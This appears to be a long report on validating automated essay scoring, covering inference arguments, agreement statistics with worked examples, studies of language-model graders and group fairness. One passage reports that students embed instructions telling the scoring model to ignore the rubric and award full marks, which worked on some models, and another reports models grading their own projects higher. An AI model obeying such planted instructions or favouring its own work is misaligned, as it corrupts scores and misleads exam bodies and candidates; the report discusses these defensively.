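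A neural network does not provide a list of features to check. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, write that the field has yet to develop a widely accepted solution for interpretable scoring in large real-world exams. Researchers can still test the model by altering an essay and scoring it again. If they change "failed a test" to "failed a moon" and the score stays at 3, or if they add a paragraph of padding and it rises to 4, the inference from the score to the student's writing ability is doubtful.

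**Evaluation** is the inference that 3 is the score this essay deserves under the rubric. The usual evidence is agreement with trained raters, and most of what Texas published about 2024 concerns this inference. Experts can add evidence by reviewing answers at every score level to see whether they can justify the engine's scores.

The human scores need evidence first. According to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), by McCaffrey and others at ETS, which owns the TOEFL, the case for automated scores can often be no stronger than the case for the human scores behind them. The guide lists eight things to establish about human scoring, taken from a 2016 chapter by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang. For example, raters should follow the rubric in their reasoning, score unusual answers accurately, and give scores on one task that predict performance on others.

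Agreement with human scores, even excellent ones, does not fully validate an engine. ETS points out that if an exam body assigns essays to raters at random, differences between two raters can be related to test-takers' characteristics only by chance. Differences between raters and an engine, however, can be systematically related to those characteristics. If the engine undervalues short, plain sentences, every test-taker who writes that way will lose points, and the average agreement may barely reflect the problem.

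**Generalisation** is the inference that the applicant would have got about the same score on another question or another day. The exam body can check how well the engine's scores correlate across tasks, and how the engine performs on questions outside its training set. The inference fails if the applicant would have got a 4 for an equally good essay about school uniforms. With some language models, it can fail even on the same essay, because a second run produces a different score.

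**Extrapolation** is the inference from test scores to writing at university, where the applicant will have sources, days to work and a chance to revise. Researchers test it by comparing the automated scores with scores on other sections of the test, scores on other tests, or later course grades. They should make the same comparisons for human scores of the same essays. If the human scores predict first-year grades better than the engine's scores do, the raters probably noticed something that matters at university and that the engine did not measure, even if the two sets of scores agree closely.

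**Utilisation** is the inference that the university is right to turn away applicants who score below 4. The evidence concerns who gets in as a result, how they do, how different groups fare, and how teachers change their lessons. If coaching companies find that longer sentences raise scores and drill applicants to write them, scores will go up without the writing improving. That would also undermine the explanation inference, even if it held when the exam began.

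### Prediction, complement, replication or improvement

In *Probable Cause*, Williamson (2013) treats essay scoring as a problem of developing warrants, the reasons that justify drawing a conclusion from evidence. The warrant an exam body needs depends on how it thinks the engine's scores relate to human scores.

The most modest claim an exam body can make about a scoring engine is that it predicts the score a rater would give. ETS notes that developers almost always train engines to do this. An engine can predict well by counting commas, if better writers use more of them. The exam body has to show that the human scores are worth predicting and that the predictions are accurate on new essays. It also has to keep checking the predictions, since counting commas will stop working once students learn to add them.

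An exam body might instead use the engine to complement raters. For instance, the engine could measure the rate of grammatical errors consistently while raters concentrate on the argument. Perfect agreement between them would then mean that the engine was adding nothing. The exam body has to show that what the engine adds is part of the construct and that the combined score is better than the rater's alone, perhaps because it better predicts the student's performance on a second essay.

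Replication is the stronger claim that it makes no difference whether a rater or the engine scores an essay. The Standards call for a clear rationale and supporting evidence before anyone treats scores from different forms of a test as interchangeable. Bennett and colleagues list the comparisons that researchers make when a test moves from paper to computer, including the precision of the scores, their spread, their relation to other measures and the gaps between groups. Much the same comparisons are needed when scoring moves from raters to software. Similar averages would not be enough if the engine's scores clustered more tightly around the middle than the raters' scores did.

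*Beyond Faster and Cheaper, Could Automated Scoring Produce Better Scores?*, a post from the American testing consultancy Center for Assessment, proposes that automated scoring should aim to produce better scores than human raters do, rather than match them. This goal has some basis, as ETS lists rater drift, a gradual change in how raters apply the rubric, among the shortcomings that software might fix. Another of the consultancy's posts, *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, gives the hypothetical example of a task in which students must argue from given facts about sources of energy. A rater might reward a student's humour or symbolism, whereas a scoring engine might correctly treat it as off-topic.

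When an engine's score should differ from the human rater's, agreement between the two can't show that the engine is valid. The exam body needs to compare the engine's scores with something better than ordinary human scores, such as the consensus of a panel of senior examiners or samples of the student's writing from elsewhere. Otherwise, a company could describe any of its engine's errors as an improvement.

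### Why a sole score needs more evidence

The exam body also needs more evidence as the engine gains influence over the result. An engine that only checks a rater's score can cause unnecessary second readings and miss some of the rater's errors, but it can't give a student a wrong score on its own. The exam body therefore only has to show that the score differences it flags are often real errors. If it averages the two scores, it has to show that the average measures writing at least as well as the human scores it replaces. When the engine's score is the only one, all five inferences depend on the engine, and they have to hold for copied, off-topic and unusual essays as well as ordinary ones.

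Williamson and colleagues wrote the specific guidelines in their 2012 framework for engines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Texas's contractor took its limits mainly from that framework, yet the engine was the only scorer for about 72% of answers in 2024. Meeting the limits is still useful evidence, but it can't show whether removing the human rater is safe, because the limits were meant for an engine working beside one.

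Evidence that automated scores are valid for one exam does not establish that they are valid for another. An engine might do well on opinion essays by adults applying to graduate school, but a state that wants to use it for nine-year-olds' answers about a story has a different construct to measure, different writers and raters, and a different decision to justify. Some of the earlier work, such as tests showing that the software counts grammatical errors correctly, would carry over, but the inferences about what the scores mean would not. ETS, building on Bennett and Zhang's chapter, tells testing programmes to tailor their approach to the particular test and its uses, and declines to set a single acceptable threshold for all of them.

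Later analyses can also contradict earlier evidence about the same exam. Bennett and colleagues describe the case of PARCC, a set of school tests that several American states offered on paper and on computer. Studies from the field test and the first live year found mostly negligible differences between the two versions. Later analyses in some districts and states found that students who took the paper version scored higher than those studies had suggested. One possible reason is that the researchers had not matched the two groups of students properly. The case did not involve essay engines, but an exam body that compares scores from before and after a switch to software could easily make the same mistake.

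### What the professional guides add

The ETS guide turns the general principles into routine work. Its basic cycle is to carry out a procedure, document it and evaluate the results. An exam body repeats the cycle for the question, for the setting in which students answer it, for the scoring of each answer, and for the calculation of the reported score. The guide's detailed advice includes:

- training and evaluating the engine on separate samples, both representative of the people who take the test;
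- testing it separately on unusual answers, such as those in the wrong language or too short to score;
- using a statistical method that people can explain, unless a more complex one is substantially more accurate;
- comparing human and machine results for whole sections of the test as well as single answers;
- archiving the data, so that someone can evaluate the engine again later.

Outside specialists reviewed the guide, but the company that wrote it makes scoring engines and sells tests, so its interests differ from those of test takers.

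The *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) come from the International Test Commission, an association of testing organisations and psychologists, and the Association of Test Publishers, a trade body. They are broader than the ETS guide, covering scoring as one part of technology-based testing alongside matters such as delivery and security. An exam body would probably use them to check the system around the engine and turn to the ETS guide for the evidence behind a score. ACT (2021), a brief from the company behind the American college admission test, lists several more documents relevant to automated scoring, including the Commission's guidelines on quality control and a code of fair testing practices. None of these documents approves an engine, so readers still need to see the results when an exam body says it has followed them.

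### Extra evidence for language models

A prompted language model does not use features chosen to match the rubric, and it has not been trained on human scores for the task. Casabianca and colleagues, who worked at ETS, therefore ask for all the applicable validity evidence that a feature-based engine needs, and several other kinds as well.

The exam body should record why it chose a particular model, what is known about the model's training data, and how the model performs on established fairness measures. It should also keep the exact prompt and the results of any alternative prompts it tried, because small wording changes can greatly change the output. If it has the model generate reasons for its scores, experts should compare them with the reasons they would give.

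It also has to score the same answers repeatedly over time. The researchers tried this with the models at their least random setting. Their fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama gave perfectly consistent scores, but GPT-4 did not. Renting a model over the internet adds another problem, because the provider can withdraw the version that an exam body has tested.

Some students write instructions to the scoring model in their essays, such as telling it to ignore the rubric and award full marks. Researchers found that this worked on only some of the models they tested.

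To show what such a file of evidence would look like, they had GPT-4 score more than a thousand essays from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for prospective teachers. GPT-4 received the question, the rubric and the essay, but no scored examples. Trained raters and ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, had already scored the essays.

| | GRE | Praxis | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a human score (QWK): e-rater | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
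| Agreement with a human score (QWK): GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with a second rater: first rater | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with a second rater: GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with a second rater: average of GPT-4 and e-rater | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

On the TOEFL, GPT-4's scores correlated more closely with the second rater's scores than the first rater's did. That result alone doesn't establish that GPT-4 could replace a rater. On Praxis, the same model did far worse than a person, so results from one exam can't stand in for results from another. The TOEFL result is also shaky because it comes from 123 essays, and in a larger set of 339, GPT-4's correlation with the first rater was only 0.61.

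Casabianca and colleagues caution that even strong agreement between automated and human scores doesn't show that the reasons for it are appropriate. Content experts judged the reasons GPT-4 gave for its scores to be accurate for 65% of the essays they reviewed. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 typically scored essays a point higher than raters did when the raters gave a 1, 2 or 3, and a point lower when they gave a 6. The prompt also told GPT-4 to give a zero to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. No one can tell how GPT-4 interpreted that instruction, or whether it affected the scores of essays that did not deserve a zero.

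There was some evidence that GPT-4 could complement e-rater. After the researchers controlled for e-rater's score, GPT-4's scores still had a correlation of 0.37 with human scores across the three tests. GPT-4's scores therefore reflected something raters valued that e-rater's did not, though the study can't show what it was. On Praxis, however, averaging GPT-4's score with the first rater's reduced the correlation with the second rater's score from 0.94 to 0.82.

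The researchers noted that they had not scored the essays again at another time, compared the scores with other sections of the tests, or analysed how GPT-4 handled unusual essays. They also had too few essays to compare groups of test-takers. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to support using GPT-4's scores in these exams without combining them with e-rater's scores, human scores or both, and said they would keep e-rater.

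ETS was comparing a rival's product with its own, and e-rater had the advantage of training on human scores. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The list of missing evidence still applies, because a newer model would need the same studies. Those studies take a lot of expert time, and the researchers warn that an off-the-shelf model may save less money than exam bodies hope.

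### LanguageCert's phased programme

Nobody can gather all this evidence in one study, so the order matters. LanguageCert, which runs English exams, is validating its writing engine in three phases. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports the first, which compared the engine's scores with final human scores from live tests. In Phase 2, several raters will score each essay independently, so that the researchers can compare how far the engine's scores differ from the raters' with how far raters normally differ from one another. Phase 3 will examine groups of test-takers.

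Phase 1 covered 2,394 people, each of whom wrote two pieces. Raters and the engine scored each piece on four criteria worth up to 8 points each, for a maximum of 32. Their total scores correlated at 0.87 on both tasks. The correlation was weakest for organisation and coherence, at about 0.75. In about 1.5% of cases, the engine's score differed enough from the final human score to require a senior examiner's review, compared with about 10% of essays when two people score them.

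That last comparison favors the engine because LanguageCert compared it with human scores that senior examiners had already corrected where necessary, but compared the raters with each other before any correction. Coniam and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the fair comparison to Phase 2, though they still describe the engine's rate as substantially lower than the human one in their conclusion.

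The correlation also does not show that the engine never gave more than 28 on the first task or 27 on the second, although raters gave scores as high as 32. A candidate with full marks from the raters would have lost at least 4 points under the engine. The paper nevertheless describes the engine as comparable to an experienced rater in the range of scores it awards. The engine's lower maximum could matter a great deal to a strong candidate who needs a top grade, but hardly at all to one near the middle.

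LanguageCert is assessing its own engine, and it chose the data, the limits and the wording of the conclusions. It deserves credit for publishing the limitations and stating that Phase 1 is not a complete validation. But the paper doesn't report whether the engine had been trained on any of the essays in the study, and it doesn't specify any result in the later phases that would stop the programme. The sequence makes sense if Phase 1 only qualifies the engine for Phase 2. If an exam body let an engine decide scores after a study like this, its candidates would bear the risk of any problems found in the later phases.

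### A checklist for exam bodies

ETS warns against using its practices simply as a checklist, because much depends on judgement about the particular test. The items below present the main evidence in chronological order.

**Before launch**

- State what the scores mean, who will use them and for which decisions. State whether the engine is supposed to predict, complement, replicate or improve on human scores.
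- Set the limits for success and failure before seeing any results, and decide who has the power to stop the project.
- Check the rubric and the human scores before training or judging an engine on them.
- Test the engine on answers from this exam that it has never seen, including copied, off-topic and nonsensical ones. For a language model, include answers that contain instructions to the scorer.
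- Compare the scores with other measures of the same skill, and compare results between groups.
- If the exam body owns the engine, give outside experts enough access to repeat the analysis.

**At launch**

- Fix the version of the engine, its settings and any prompt, and archive them with the test data.
- Tell score users how many answers people read and whose score counts.
- Have raters score a random sample without seeing the engine's scores, starting with the first live session.
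- Check that the people taking the test resemble those in the earlier studies.

**After launch**

- Give the engine the same set of old answers at every session. If their scores change, the engine has changed, whatever the new students are like.
- Repeat the relevant studies after an update, a new type of question or a shift in who takes the test.
- Look for signs that coaching has raised scores without improving writing.
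- Once students have course grades or other later results, check whether the scores predicted them and whether the decisions were justified.

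## Agreement with human scores and its limits

Exam bodies and test companies usually defend a scoring engine by arguing that trained raters' scores are valid and the engine's scores agree with them, so the engine's scores are valid too. This argument is attractive partly because the evidence for it is easy to collect. An exam body that already issues raters' scores has accepted that they are valid, and it can check the engine's agreement with them within weeks, using essays it has on file, whereas evidence from later course grades takes years. The check is worth doing because an engine that disagrees badly with competent raters is almost certainly unfit for use, but it is much less clear that good agreement makes an engine fit for use.

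### How good the human scores are

In Estonia, two assessors independently score each upper secondary school-leaving essay, and the student gets the average. A third assessor reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third reading in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Few students appealed, but 51% of the 69 who did in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 got a higher score. The appeals show that another reading can change a score even after the full procedure, but the percentages are not error rates because students chose whether to appeal, just as Texas districts choose which tests to submit for rescoring.

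An exam body can measure that kind of inconsistency, but a preference that its raters share is much harder to detect. The Center for Assessment describes the temptation for raters to overlook a missing element when they agree with the student's beliefs. If most raters do this, an engine trained on their scores will probably do the same, and its agreement with them will look like evidence of quality.

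Studies also differ in what they count as the human score. It may be one rater's score, the average of two, or the final score after a senior examiner has settled a dispute. The same engine can look better or worse depending on which the researchers choose.

### Five measures of agreement

Suppose a rater and an engine each score the same 100 essays from 1 to 3.

| | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Total |
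|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater gives 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Rater gives 2 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Rater gives 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same score from the engine and the human rater. The diagonal of the table adds up to 70 of the 100 essays, so exact agreement is 70%. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. If the engine had assigned its 25 ones, 50 twos and 25 threes at random, it would still have matched the rater on about 35% of the essays. Exact agreement also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 3 scored as a 1 counts the same as a 3 scored as a 2.

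Correlation, here 0.73, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores any constant difference between them, so an engine that scored every essay exactly one point below the rater would have a perfect correlation of 1 and an exact agreement of zero.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes account of both luck and the size of the errors:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

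O is the number of essays that the rater scored i and the engine scored j. E is the number expected by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of essays. The number of possible scores is k. With three scores, the weight w is 0 for a match, ¼ for a one-point difference and 1 for a two-point difference.

In the example, 30 essays differ by one point and none by two, so the top of the fraction is 30 × ¼, or 7.5. By chance, 50 essays would differ by one point and 15 by two, so the bottom is 50 × ¼ + 15 × 1, or 27.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 7.5/27.5, or 0.73. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

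The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the engine's average score minus the rater's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Both averages are 2.0, so the SMD is 0.

Yet the engine gives a lower score to a third of the essays that the rater gave the top score. The SMD doesn't reflect this because the engine also raises ten of the rater's 1s to 2s, and these increases cancel out the decreases.

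All four measures compare the engine with the score that one rater happened to give. A fifth, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), compares it with the average score that a very large number of raters would give the same essay. Measurement specialists call that average the true score, although it is only "true" to what raters think. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define the measure as

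PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between engine scores and true scores) / (variance of true scores)

A perfect engine gets 1, and an engine that does no better than giving every essay the average score gets 0. Nobody can observe true scores, but researchers can estimate both quantities if two raters have scored some of the essays.

In the example, the average squared gap between the engine and the rater is 0.30, and the variance of the rater's scores is 0.60. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.80, a fifth of that variance, 0.12, is rater error, and the remaining 0.48 is the variance of the true scores. Subtracting the rater error from the average squared gap leaves 0.18, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.18/0.48, or about 0.63. If the two raters correlate at only 0.60, the same calculation gives 0.83.

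When human raters are less consistent, they account for more of the disagreement between their scores and the engine's, so the engine looks better. But an exam body that defends its engine this way also admits that it trained and tested the engine on unreliable scores.

Rater error also explains how an engine can agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.70, an engine that predicted the true score perfectly would correlate with either rater at √0.70, or about 0.84, because its scores would contain no random error. Consistency alone could explain why the engine did slightly better than a second rater on short answers in the Texas Education Agency's study.

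### The 2012 thresholds

Texas took most of its limits from Williamson and colleagues' 2012 framework, which is common practice. Casabianca and colleagues and Wilkens and colleagues both describe the framework's three main limits the same way: a QWK of at least 0.70, a QWK less than 0.10 below that between two human raters, and an SMD within 0.15 of zero.

The threshold is 0.70 because at that level the engine accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). The choice of half is a convention and isn't based on how many students would get a wrong result. The other criterion limits how far the engine's agreement with a human rater can fall below the agreement between two human raters. This makes more sense because it compares the engine with what a second rater would have achieved, but it is easier to meet when the raters agree poorly.

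The engine in the worked example has a QWK of 0.73 and an SMD of 0. It meets all three limits if the QWK between two human raters is no higher than about 0.82, even though it lowers a third of the top scores.

Williamson and colleagues offered these three figures as guidelines and asked for more than the figures alone. According to Wilkens and colleagues, an exam body should first assess the quality of the human scores. It should also identify the kinds of answer the engine can't handle, decide how large a disagreement calls for another rater, and simulate replacing human scores with the engine's to see the effect on reported results. This simulation would expose the problem with the top scores in the example.

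Whether an engine meets a fixed QWK limit also depends heavily on who takes the test. Suppose the same engine scores another 100 essays, to which the rater gives 18 ones, 64 twos and 18 threes, and makes mistakes at the same rate for each score as before. Exact agreement rises to 72%, but QWK falls to 0.63, so the engine now fails even though it is no less accurate at any score. QWK measures disagreements relative to those expected by chance, which are smaller when scores vary less. The reverse can happen when researchers assemble a sample with similar numbers of essays at every level, as Wilkens and colleagues did for the French certificate. If most people who take the live exam are in the middle levels, QWK will probably be higher in the sample than in the live exam.

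PRMSE has no established threshold. Casabianca and colleagues suggest avoiding engines with a value below 0.70 unless other evidence supports their scores. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would consider how much the answer contributes to the total score and what is at stake. They also mention a question on which an engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25, which they take as a sign that thresholds for one measure don't carry over to another. However, the formulas imply that a QWK of 0.86 with equal averages should produce a PRMSE above 0.4 on the same scores, so the low value may have another cause, such as estimates from different samples or too few essays with two human scores. PRMSE is a better measure in principle, but it requires a good sample of essays that two people have scored.

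### Results from exams

Published results for language models vary widely. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) cites a review of 49 studies in which QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Much of that range may come from differences in the tasks, the students and the human scores. Studies that use answers from real exams are the most relevant here.

A research project led from Cambridge, described in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, compared three language models with the official marks on more than 750 psychology exam essays from three British universities. The researchers tried several ways of prompting Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, kept the one that worked best, and also combined the three models' marks. The combined marks produced these results:

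| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

None of the three reaches 0.70, although OpRaise describes the Cambridge figure as close to what two human markers would achieve. The average error was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but QWK was much lower at Nottingham. A narrower spread of human marks there could explain this, as in the example with fewer ones and threes. A narrower spread can't fully explain the low figures for Manchester Metropolitan, because the average error was also larger there.

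All the models gave too many middling marks. On average, they gave several marks fewer than the human marker to essays the human had marked at 75, and several more to those marked at 50. Talmi, one of the researchers, told the University of Cambridge that relying heavily on current models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance".

Part of that pattern would appear with any second reader. Some of the essays with a 75 had a generous marker, so another person would also give the group lower marks on average. But a second person's marks would normally be about as spread out as the first's. The models' marks had only 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university, and inconsistent human marking can't explain that. LanguageCert's engine had a similar fault, since it never gave anyone full marks.

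AlGhamdi's own study appears far more favourable. Claude Code, a system that let Claude Opus 4.6 read files and divide up the work, scored handwritten midterm exams from a computer graphics course at a Saudi university. The exam was worth 20 marks, and the answers mixed Arabic and English. On a sample of 20 papers, Claude Code's totals correlated at 0.97 with those of AlGhamdi, who teaches the course and was the only human rater.

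The engine also scored systematically higher than the human raters, by 0.68 marks on average. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the human scores gives an SMD of about 0.24, well above the 2012 limit of 0.15. Correlation doesn't reveal this kind of bias, however large.

Even the 0.97 should be discounted somewhat, because the published figures for the 20 papers use revised scores. AlGhamdi scored the papers before seeing the engine's scores, but then re-examined disagreements of half a mark or more and changed eleven human scores and seven of the engine's, raising eight of the human scores to match the engine's. In a separate sample of 15, where AlGhamdi revised nothing, the correlation was 0.95 and the engine's totals were 1.18 marks too high on average. The samples are small, and chance could account for some of the difference, but the second result is the better guide to how the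 engine compares with a person working independently.

Totals can also hide poor scoring of individual questions. Five of the 20 marks came from multiple-choice questions, on which the engine and AlGhamdi agreed almost perfectly. On two questions about refresh rates and frame rates, QWK was only 0.26 and 0.15. The engine tended to credit students for defining the terms correctly even when they did not address the misleading advice the question asked about.

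In Estonia, Karjus and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini models on essays from a 2024 trial of the digital exam, 781 from year 9 and 764 from year 12. Two assessors had scored each essay out of 27. The models received the official rubric but no scored examples. The researchers conclude that automated scoring can perform comparably to human raters and that its scores tend to fall within the human range.

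That is encouraging for a language with about 900,000 native speakers and therefore relatively little text for training models. But a score falls within the human range most easily when the human raters disagree most. One essay received 19 points from one assessor and zero from another (possibly an error in the data), so any score from 0 to 19 would fall within the range. The trial also had no consequences for students, and some wrote only a title, a few words or a poem. The researchers kept these essays in the data. An engine can easily recognise a nearly empty answer, and matches on such answers raise the overall agreement without showing that the engine can tell a good essay from a fairly good one.

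For the French certificate, Wilkens and colleagues used essays from the exam itself and a second set of 961 essays, each scored by at least nine raters. The second set addresses a weakness in most studies of this kind, which is that when an engine and a single rater disagree, either may be wrong. The average of nine raters is close to the true score. If two raters correlate at 0.70, the average of nine has a reliability of about 0.95. The engines were not trained on any of these essays, so the set also tests whether their performance carries over to new writing.

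In two earlier studies of fine-tuned models that Wilkens and colleagues cite, French engines scored only 0.56 and 0.57 on F1, where a perfect engine would score 1. F1 combines how often the engine is right when it assigns a level with how many of the essays at that level it finds. Their review also identifies a problem for exams that change their questions regularly. In one study of English essays, QWK fell by 0.225 when researchers replaced engines built for particular questions with one meant to work on any question.

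Results from coursework may not apply to exams, because students have days or weeks to complete coursework and it may include data or code as well as writing. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven language models write projects based on an assignment for third-year statistics students and grade one another's work against a 26-item rubric. When the same model graded the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. Models also gave their own projects about 9 points more than the other models gave them.

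By contrast, when the psychology exam essays were scored repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The studies used different models and different material, so they can't show whether coursework itself made the scores less stable. Still, an exam body should not assume that a model will score long projects as consistently as it scores essays.

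### Why an engine's disagreements are different

The ETS guide points out that the differences between an engine's scores and raters' scores can depend systematically on who wrote the essay. Suppose an engine has learned to take a point off essays that open with a personal story, as half of the raters do. If one rater takes off the point, a second may well not, but the engine will take it off every time. If one essay in twenty opens with a story, this deduction can reduce exact agreement by at most five percentage points, which would look like ordinary disagreement between raters. If one group of test-takers opens with stories more often than others, the deduction also raises a question of fairness between groups.

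Using a second engine as a check may not help much. In OpRaise's study, the QWK between any two of the three models was above 0.74, higher than the combined models' QWK with the human marks at any of the universities. The models also all gave slightly higher marks to longer essays and to essays with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words, though these features had almost no relation to the human marks. The models may agree because they give too much weight to the same features, or because their marks reflect some real quality that busy markers missed. A study that treats the human mark as correct can't separate the two explanations.

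Xiao, Patz and Wilson (2026), in a study that Xiao summarises in *New Publication*, examined what systematic errors do to results in exams that combine human raters and machine learning. They used the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates a student's ability while allowing for the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the raters. In its usual form, it is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − question difficulty − rater severity − step k

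where Pₖ is the probability that the student gets score k, and step k reflects how hard it is to move from the score below to k. An engine can enter this model as one more rater with a severity of its own.

They found that systematic rater bias, rather than random inconsistency in the machine, was the main source of error in the estimates. This may be because random errors partly cancel out over several answers, while bias does not. For example, if an engine's score for each answer has a random error of about 0.6 points and is also 0.3 points too harsh, the random error in a student's average over nine answers falls to 0.2 points, but the harshness remains 0.3. An exam body that averages scores from several runs of a language model will therefore reduce the random error but not the larger bias.

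If raters and the engine have scored enough of the same answers, the model can estimate the engine's harshness and correct for it. The formula above gives each rater a single severity, so it could correct an engine that scores everyone half a point too low, but it can't properly correct one that scores the best essays too low and the worst too high, as the scoring models in the OpRaise study did.

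### Errors near a pass mark

An error of one point matters most when it moves a student across a boundary. If the pass mark in the worked example is 3, automated scoring fails ten of the 30 essays that the rater would pass and passes five that the rater would fail. If the pass mark is 2, it fails only five of the 70 that the rater would pass, but passes ten of the 30 that the rater would fail. The table and its QWK are the same in both cases. A university worried about admitting unprepared students and an applicant worried about unfair rejection would prefer different pass marks, and neither could use QWK to work out how many such errors to expect.

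Students just above and just below a pass mark have almost the same ability, so putting one of them on the wrong side is a small measurement error. But a visa office or university that applies a strict cut-off will reject a student wrongly placed below the mark, just as it would someone who scored far lower.

Older studies that AlGhamdi reviews show that automated scores can be close to human scores overall but still lead to many different grades or pass decisions. In one, 70% of ChatGPT 3.5's scores on 463 master's-level answers were within 10% of the teacher's, but its chance-corrected agreement on letter grades was only 0.14. In another, GPT-4 scored 252 thermodynamics exams at ETH Zürich. About 95% of the students it identified as passing had passed, but it identified only about half of those who passed. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks, but an exam body would still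 need the equivalent figures for its own pass mark, because they can't be inferred from a high correlation.

Even small scoring errors on one question can change students' results. Casabianca and colleagues tested this with data from 11,532 school students who took an English proficiency test with four performance levels. They added random noise to an engine's scores on a single question worth 2 points and recalculated everyone's level. On the shortest version of the test, with 16 questions, the engine's original scores put about 1.2% of students at a different level than human scores would have. With enough noise to lower the QWK to 0.74, still above the usual minimum, the figure rose to 3.3%, or about 380 students. At a QWK of 0.62, it was nearly 10%. The effects were smaller on the full test, where the question counted for less, but they could be larger on an exam where the engine scored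 most of the questions.

One remedy is to send borderline papers to human raters, though there may be many of them. AlGhamdi's system flagged any paper within two marks of a grade boundary. With boundaries at 10, 14 and 17 out of 20, and most students scoring between 10 and 15, it flagged 46 of the 60 papers. The wide margin was reasonable because the engine's totals could plausibly be up to 2 marks too high, but an exam body using the same margin and boundaries would save little human work.

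When an engine pulls scores towards the middle, the effect also depends on where the grade boundary lies. OpRaise's models agreed on average with human markers in the upper 50s and low 60s. In Britain, 60 is the boundary between a lower and an upper second-class degree, so the bias was probably small there, but it was more serious around 70, where first-class marks begin. The models' scores could therefore be fairly unbiased at the upper-second boundary and still keep many students from getting a first.

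### From agreement to validity

Suppose raters' scores correlate at 0.70 with the writing skill an exam is meant to measure, and an engine's scores correlate at 0.70 with the raters' scores. The correlation between the engine's scores and the skill could then be anything from about zero to 1, so the engine may not measure the skill even moderately well.

In the extreme case where the engine reproduced only the part of the raters' scores unrelated to the skill, such as a shared liking for long essays, its correlation with the skill would be about zero. If the engine's scores were connected with the skill only through the raters' scores, the correlation would be 0.49. Better agreement narrows the range of possible values. If the engine's correlation with the human scores and the human scores' correlation with the skill are both 0.90, the engine's correlation with the skill must be at least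 0.62. High agreement with very good human scores is therefore real evidence of validity, but agreement that only just meets the 2012 limit provides little.

Defenders of the argument can reply that an exam body doesn't need to prove all this again for the engine, because universities and employers already act on raters' scores and an engine that reproduces those scores does no new harm. This reply works if the engine's errors are as small and as scattered as a second rater's. Texas came close to showing that its engine's errors were that small on most of its questions, at least for a random sample of answers. On the psychology essays, the models' errors were larger than a second rater's at two of the three universities, and they varied with the quality of the essay.

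## Fairness between groups of test-takers

The language models that scored the psychology essays made errors that depended on the essay's quality. An engine's errors can also depend on who wrote the essay, which may make the exam unfair to a whole group. Specialists often define fairness in testing as comparable validity for identifiable groups, meaning that a score of 4 should support the same conclusion about a student whatever the student's first language, race, gender or disability. Fairness is broader in the Standards, where *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) identifies four general views of it: equitable treatment of test-takers, access to the construct, lack of measurement bias, and valid interpretation and use of scores. A scoring engine mainly affects the last two.

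Scores can be comparably valid for two groups even if the groups' averages differ. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007 by speakers of 11 languages. Trained raters had placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the highest of three bands, but only 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays. The German speakers who took the test may have written better English, in which case an engine that gave both groups the same average would mislead universities. Bulut and colleagues call a difference in group averages "impact" and explain that it can combine real differences with differences the test creates.

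An engine might be right on average for two groups but still be unfair to one, because larger random errors in that group's scores would put more of its members on the wrong side of a pass mark. According to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), studies of groups in live exams have mostly compared averages and paid little attention to differences in random error.

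Good overall agreement can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 5% of test-takers belong to a group whose essays the engine scores half a point too low, while it is right on average for everyone else. The overall average falls by only 0.025 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, this is well within the usual limit of 0.15, and QWK drops by less than 0.01. Exam bodies therefore have to check each group separately. Nesbitt and Quesen, in *Machines Imitating Humans*, give 0.10 standard deviations as an example limit for these checks.

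### Two tests that can disagree

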